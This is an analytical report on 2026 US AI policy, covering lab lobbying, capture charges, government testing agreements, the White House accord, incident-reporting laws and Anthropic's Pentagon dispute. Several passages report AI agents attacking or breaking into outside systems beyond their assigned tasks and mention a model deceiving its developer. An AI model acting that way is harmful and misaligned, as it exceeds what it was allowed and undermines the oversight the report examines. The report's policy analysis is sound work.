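| Colorado AI Act | xAI: strike it down | Legislators replaced it | The Justice Department; Polis's own doubts | Partly |
| Connecticut SB 5 | CCIA: veto it | Lamont signed it | Legislators who wanted state rules | No |
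| Preemption in Congress | OpenAI and trade groups: override state laws | No statute by early December 2026 | For the failure: both parties' defence of state powers | No |

None of the 11 cases meets the whole standard. In the three marked "partly", companies asked for a weaker or later rule and largely got it, but other powerful people wanted the same thing. The 11 cases also include only requests that were made public. In July 2026 the White House shared draft safety standards with the leading labs for comment. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that no draft was public by the end of the month, so outsiders could not compare texts to see whether the labs' comments changed the standards.

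### When companies ask for rules

Several AI labs asked for stronger rules in 2026, and their motives are harder to interpret than those of a company that asks for weaker ones. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body to set standards, but they disagreed over how much power Washington should have. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the FAA, that could block a release.

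Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Two developments, he wrote, had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately. The agreement between companies would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

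On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Labs would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block releases, training or internal use.
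- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A lab could not use a much more capable model to help develop the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and could stop models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

He also wanted federal preemption to be limited, with federal law mainly a floor and states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The blogger thezvi quotes him on both points and agrees with him in the commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

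OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks these thresholds could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The proposal asks for shared industry standards, which labs could in principle adopt without a law, whereas Amodei asked for a legal mandate.

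### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules would impose fixed costs that large labs could absorb and smaller developers could not. In September, Vice President JD Vance had said he found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

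Some critics who want much more regulation than Sacks does also distrust the labs' part in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The financial analyst Harrison Rolfes expects the largest labs to use safety as a "moat" against smaller rivals, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

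The companies respond that their position is consistent and that they have given something up for it. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and later said the pause had done real harm to its competitive position.

Motives are poor evidence here, because a critic can find a selfish one in almost any circumstances. Karpf suspected Anthropic in September because it was ahead. After the November essay, a Korean opinion article in OhmyNews, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, argued that Anthropic was suspect because Google was catching up. Both suspicions are plausible, because a leader may want to keep its lead and a company under pressure may want its rivals to slow down. But if being ahead and losing ground both count against Anthropic,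 we can't use its market position to judge whether its concern is sincere, and the contents of the rules are easier to judge.

### Who would bear the costs

If a new law cost every covered company $5 million a year in audits and staff, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million, but 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $5 billion. Sacks is right that such a rule would favour large labs if it covered every company.

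Obernolte and Trahan's June draft required audits only of labs with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $5 million cost would be less than 1% of a covered lab's revenue. According to amuseonx, the FRONTIER Act would place the heaviest duties only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These thresholds would make the rules expensive mainly for the largest labs, including those that asked for the rules.

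Sacks objected to a different threshold, 10²⁵ training operations, which he claimed Anthropic's lobbyists wanted in the law. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), about a hundredth of the figure for leading models. He added that a startup that adapted an openly available model of that size would presumably take on all the duties. So far this is an allegation about what lobbyists say in private. In his essay, Amodei proposes covering only frontier companies and gives no numbers for the capability thresholds. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies. If Anthropic published the bill language its lobbyists recommend, anyone could check whether it matches the essay.

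The danger that Sacks describes depends on how the law is written. The EU also uses 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for its strictest duties, but under its guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Congress could copy that rule or add a revenue test. Exempting small companies is also risky, because they can release dangerous models, and people can download some of these and remove the safeguards.

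A threshold that protects small companies can still stop one from growing. Amuseonx worries that if only a few firms qualify as the licensed assessors the FRONTIER Act relies on, a growing lab might wait months for an assessment while its money runs out. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, review the assessor market every year, but a review alone would not shorten the wait.

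The largest labs might also gain at their customers' expense without excluding anyone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a passage from OpenAI's memo that similarly defends shared standards as a way to protect companies that are more cautious than their rivals. A sincere lab would want this because it may lose its customers if it slows down alone, but a cartel would want it too, because its members earn more when none of them has to race. It therefore matters who decides when the limits apply. An agency that sets them in public leaves less room for a private bargain than an agreement among the labs does.

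### Whether the rules would constrain the labs

The proposals differ greatly in how much they would change what labs do. The major labs already test their models before release and publish some risk reports, so a law that only required them to continue would change little. Thezvi doubts that audits and tests would effectively constrain labs, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. A lab can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a document other than the one it uses to run the company.

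A power to block training or releases would be a serious constraint, and so would the waiting period. If a new model would make a lab's research 50% faster, waiting 90 days to use it would lose the lab the equivalent of 45 days of research at the old speed. Anthropic has imposed a version of this rule on itself, but its trial period is only 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. In the same example, the lab would lose about seven days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This partly answers TechRadar's point in September that no supporter of pacing had named a model it would delay, though a company can reverse a voluntary step at any time.

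Embedded evaluators are somewhere in between. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press in September that the labs were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them, not asking for more oversight from the centre. The Gujarat auditing trial set out to replace that kind of arrangement. Amodei's November outline meets some of Stosz's criticism by giving government agencies or licensed outsiders a role and making access compulsory. But thezvi reports that labs have so far given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

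In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety techniques, including model evaluations and methods for making models behave as intended, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. For example, if a lab invents a test for dangerous behaviour and offers to run it, officials may focus on the passing score and stop asking whether the lab should build the model or who would pay if it caused harm. Even a test that works perfectly could narrow what officials think they can regulate.

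They describe a way that oversight can weaken, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their argument fits the voluntary accord that labs signed at the White House in September better than Amodei's second essay, in which he asks for binding law and would keep companies liable and let states go further. It is a closer fit for OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, since a lab that supplies the measure has an advantage in arguing about where to set the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, made a related complaint to the Associated Press that all the talk of caution is reducing public pressure for action.

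On present evidence, Sacks's charge is weak against the written proposals, which would burden the largest labs most. It would be stronger against a law that set a low compute threshold and didn't exempt small companies, or one that required audits without the power to block. Labs could accept either law and still claim that Congress had done what they asked.

### What Congress has done since September

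Congress had passed no new AI safety law by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. But Saxena reports that 11 bills from the original draft had cleared a House committee and none had yet reached the floor. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat who works on AI, wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thought outside audits were not enough.

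The midterm elections changed the bargaining. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

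Her revision matches what Amodei wanted on several points, but the timing is a reason not to give him all the credit. She published her plan for a federal floor 11 days before he publicly asked for one in his second essay, and after an election that gave her party less reason to compromise on state laws. The new audits came after his September warning about AI that builds AI, but also after the summer's hacking incidents, which would have alarmed legislators even without his warning.

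House members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and inform Congress. This plan is close to what Hatfield-Dodds had in mind. It could produce answers quickly, but it could also leave Congress dependent on a lab's own account of its accident.

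President Trump can veto any bill. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. He wants strong AI legislation but expects that rules able to win that many votes would be too weak to help much. He suggests that congressional committees meanwhile question lab employees under oath about their safety tests and the models they are training, which does not require the president's signature.

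## Voluntary testing, commitments and incident reporting

Congress has passed no law requiring labs to show the federal government a model before release, so US officials, like their UK counterparts, see unreleased models only when labs agree. These voluntary arrangements come closest to the relationships that Hatfield-Dodds praised, because a lab shares something valuable without being forced to. Unlike private phone calls, they also produce official announcements and test results that outsiders can examine.

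### What the testing agreements cover

Two government bodies do most of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the British government said at the start that the institute would not be a regulator. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, then under an earlier name, signed its first agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release.

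Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They allow work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

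NIST adds that labs frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. A released model usually refuses to help plan an attack, so an outsider who tests it learns mostly how well its refusals work. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them, and officials can't buy that version of a closed model.

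NIST did not state who may publish the results or whether CAISI can delay a release. The two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, so labs have accepted some publication of results. But neither institute has the legal power to hold back a model. CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, so an administration can reshape it without asking Congress.

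### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Concern about Mythos led to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

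The order set up a second route for testing, led by security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Only cyber capabilities count towards the designation, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

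Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that companies wanted 14. The final order set 30, so companies got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that in late May the White House had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks pressed Trump overnight to drop it.

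The companies' wishes may not explain the whole reduction, because Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials who worried about security and others who opposed regulation. Still, three people with access to the president stopped a signing ceremony at a day's notice. Mondaq also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is worth money, so a lab and a friendly official could use the lack of criteria to favour particular companies.

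### Testing moves out of public view

About a week after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. They had also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power and giving it more resources.

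Officials imposed the silence, and OpenAI defended CAISI, the body that tests its models. Someone who fears capture might have expected labs to want the silence and officials to resist it. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, since it had worked with CAISI for almost two years and analysts quoted in the report thought security officials might slow down releases.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order's voluntary framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials planned to discuss it with companies that week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because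 the framework was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether labs were following it.

CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publication in November. It had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Three senior staff were due to move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

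Some people think the move could bring the unit more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or tone down findings in deference to the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the findings stay unpublished.

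The UK institute still publishes, which makes its access to models more important to everyone outside government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies". If the labs go along with this, a good relationship with them will no longer be enough to secure the institute's access, which will also depend on the US government's goodwill.

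### What governments learned, and what changed

The clearest benefits so far are repairs to products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them. Both companies had an interest in making the partnership look useful, but their accounts are specific, and a company is unlikely to invent flaws in its own products. Private security researchers also find such flaws, and might have found these later if the government testers had not.

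The UK institute's cyber evaluations in 2026 showed that the newest models could complete longer and harder simulated attacks than earlier ones, and that this ability was growing quickly. In September the institute also reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had tested with some safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assigned task, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model.

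Officials could have learned some of this without special access, because labs publish their own test results and skilled outsiders can measure a model once it is on sale. But officials could not easily have got a comparison of models elsewhere that was made by testers who work for none of the labs, using versions that no customer can buy. They also got this comparison early. A month's warning is useful to a government that has to protect hospitals and power stations, even if everyone would have known the same facts a month later.

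Changed release decisions are much harder to find. NIST credits the agreements with voluntary improvements to products but does not claim that they have delayed or stopped a release. A lab might have quietly postponed a model after a bad result, and confidentiality would hide this. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best-known restriction of 2026, but the company made it before the June order, reportedly out of its own concern about what the model could do.

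Mythos changed federal policy. Within two months of its announcement, an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone created a testing process. This supports the claim that officials will act when a lab tells them what it knows. It gives less support to the claim that this requires trust. Anthropic announced the model's abilities publicly while it was in open dispute with the administration, so the disclosure did not depend on a high-trust relationship, although private briefings may have helped persuade officials.

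### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Labs have also promised much more than access for testers. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

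| Company or measure | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Sharing information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |

These scores measure public evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. A company might guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it, partly because a description of its defences could help a thief. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Wang and colleagues give the average on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the scores they list for individual companies fit the lower figure. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no such products.

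The figure most relevant to Hatfield-Dodds's claim is the one for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit, for the agreements that let CAISI examine their models. Every company belonged to a consortium that CAISI ran, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to share non-public information. By the same test, Google and Microsoft would earn the point today for their May 2026 agreements, bringing the total to four of the 16 companies. Even then, the score would show only that a lab has a way to share information, without measuring how much it shares.

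The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies described what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed second. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better. The White House started with the most prominent labs, so selection may make the commitments look more effective than they were, whereas it may have made the chemical industry's Responsible Care code look less effective.

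Later promises had deadlines, which makes lapses easier to see. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published only a draft by then. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. People were already using the model during those weeks, and a document meant to help them judge its risks would have been most useful on the first day. Neither company faced a legal penalty for being late.

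### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 rests on promises again. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
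- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The layers would help a board learn what is happening inside its own company. But the four layers require reports only to the company's directors, not to the government or the public. The accord therefore does little to reduce the information asymmetry between labs and officials, although the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

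The companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement the Gujarat trial replaced. The Associated Press notes that labs can also limit what evaluators see and stop using them.

The accord had no deadlines for two months, until officials and the companies met on 3 December and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company should have its internal team and its outside auditor, and should announce how it will implement internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date.

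Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed, so nobody could yet judge compliance. The first will be easy to check, because it concerns whether a company has an outside auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has seen enough to reach a sound judgement. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues had found the same gap in the 2023 commitments and recommended that companies publish an account of what they had done six months after making a promise. The accord's published terms do not require this.

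### How authorities learned of the 2026 incidents

Incidents are a better test of a lab's candour than planned evaluations, because a lab has more to lose by reporting an incident. In 2026, three labs' incidents became public in different ways.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The earliest events dated from April, so the public learned of them three to four months late. But Anthropic made the disclosure voluntarily, and it reported a further incident in September.

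Google confirmed an incident after the press had reported it. The confirmation is weak evidence of openness, because the company might not have disclosed the incident if no journalist had asked. It also shows how much officials may depend on reporters, who have no right to a lab's records.

OpenAI's case, which involved the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has the fullest set of dates. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

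The government therefore heard about the access 84 days after it happened, and legislators held their hearing after 110 days. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did so, and then 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A trusting relationship could have shortened the second delay but not the first, which was longer whichever day in August OpenAI found out.

Three labs are too few for a ranking, and the comparison is unfair because nobody outside can count the incidents that any lab has kept to itself. Anthropic's disclosure looks good because it came from the company. In the formal models, officials can infer bad news from a lab's silence only when they know that there is something to disclose. Officials know that a lab tests its models before release, so they can ask for missing results. But they usually don't know that an incident has happened, so a lab that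 hides one looks the same as a lab that has had none.

Testing before release may not prevent such incidents either. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result. An agent might book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way, and a tester who saw only the booking would miss it. The AP also reported that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in real settings.

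### What the law compels

Some of the same companies are also legally required to report. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must follow rules on safety testing and incident reporting, as Geo News notes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027.

| Arrangement | What the authorities receive | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
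| Agreements with CAISI and the UK institute | Access to models, by agreement | Set by agreement | None in law |
| White House accord | No reports required | None for reporting | None in law |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, and documents on request | "Without undue delay" for incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
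| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The EU's power to demand information may be more useful than its deadlines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. CAISI can only ask developers to cooperate. In the formal models' terms, the threat of a fine makes lying costly, so officials can rely more on what a lab tells them, even if they don't like or trust it.

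A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case, because these deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred. Under a 72-hour rule that covered the case and ran from the day OpenAI knew, the government would have heard at least a week sooner. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI might have been on time or more than three weeks late, depending on which day in August it learned of the incident. Neither rule would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew. To do that, a law would have to require companies to monitor their models closely enough to notice incidents.

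The laws also define incidents narrowly. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. An agent that breaks into a database without injuring anyone would probably not qualify. The EU's wider definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of health records could count. It is less clear whether the EU's definition applies to a model that a company is still testing internally.

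Mandatory reports may not reach the public either. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. There is a good argument for this, since a detailed report could help an attacker, and aviation's experience suggests that confidentiality encourages people to report. But outside experts will have to depend on the state to notice patterns, just as they depend on CAISI for test results that it no longer publishes.

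Legal reporting duties might make labs less forthcoming about anything the law doesn't cover. A company's lawyers could advise it to report only what the statute requires and to keep quiet about near misses, which might later be evidence in a lawsuit. Short and Toffel's findings on companies that police themselves count against this fear. Still, the legal minimum is not enough. Anthropic's July disclosure described break-ins that California's law probably did not require it to report, so an official who relied on that law alone might never have heard of them.

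## When the relationship breaks down or serves other ends

The commenter who objected to Hatfield-Dodds's claim in 2023 thought it left out the hardest part of dealing with governments, which is that most modern states divide power among bodies with overlapping responsibilities. Each can block an important decision, but none can push one through alone. If one ministry trusts a lab and another is hostile to it, the hostile ministry may undo whatever the friendly one has arranged.

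Suppose a testing agency persuades a lab to delay a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The defence ministry wants the model at once for its own operations, and the trade ministry wants the lab to sell it abroad before a foreign rival catches up. The agency and the lab may have good reason to trust each other, but the delay will last only as long as the two ministries allow it. Two disputes in 2026 between Anthropic and parts of the US government tested this objection.

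### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

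Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing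 law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Anthropic told the right officials what it knew about its model's failures, and they seem to have understood, but policy stayed the same. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it three days to accept his terms.

That doesn't make the policy wrong. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Michael also said Anthropic had expected the military to call during an operation if it needed an exception to the limits. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

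Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. His alternative threat, which is hard to reconcile with the first, was to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without limits, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

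The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though OpenAI is a competitor. The court's order mentions the deal but doesn't give its terms. Hegseth's January instruction suggests that any lab signing a new contract had to accept the "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. But Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, among the people who filed arguments on Anthropic's side. The employees were acting in a personal capacity.

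### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. Its lawyer said at a hearing in May that a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

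| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must officials show hostile intent? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
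| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they were responding to failed contract talks |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic because it had criticised them in the press. Lin found no concrete reason to think that the company would sabotage its own product.

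The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a contained financial loss for one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a war. In September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's reported claim that a possible military operation would break its terms.

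Lin read the same incidents differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought the designation was justified as long as Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send the government a changed version. But every lab trains its own models, so by that standard officials could designate any lab they distrust, even one that has done nothing to deserve it.

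Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. The second designation remains in force. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

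### How one department's quarrel spread

The commenter's picture of a divided government only partly fits this case. Within hours of Trump's announcement, agencies uninvolved in the dispute began to drop Claude. The personnel office blocked access to it, and the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The Treasury followed the next working day. Lin found no documented complaint about supply-chain risk from any agency in the years before. Anthropic's good relations with many parts of the government did not protect it once the president sided with the Pentagon.

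By April the government was divided again. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, before making it available outside the company. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos around the same time. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products only weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon. In May, Michael said Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

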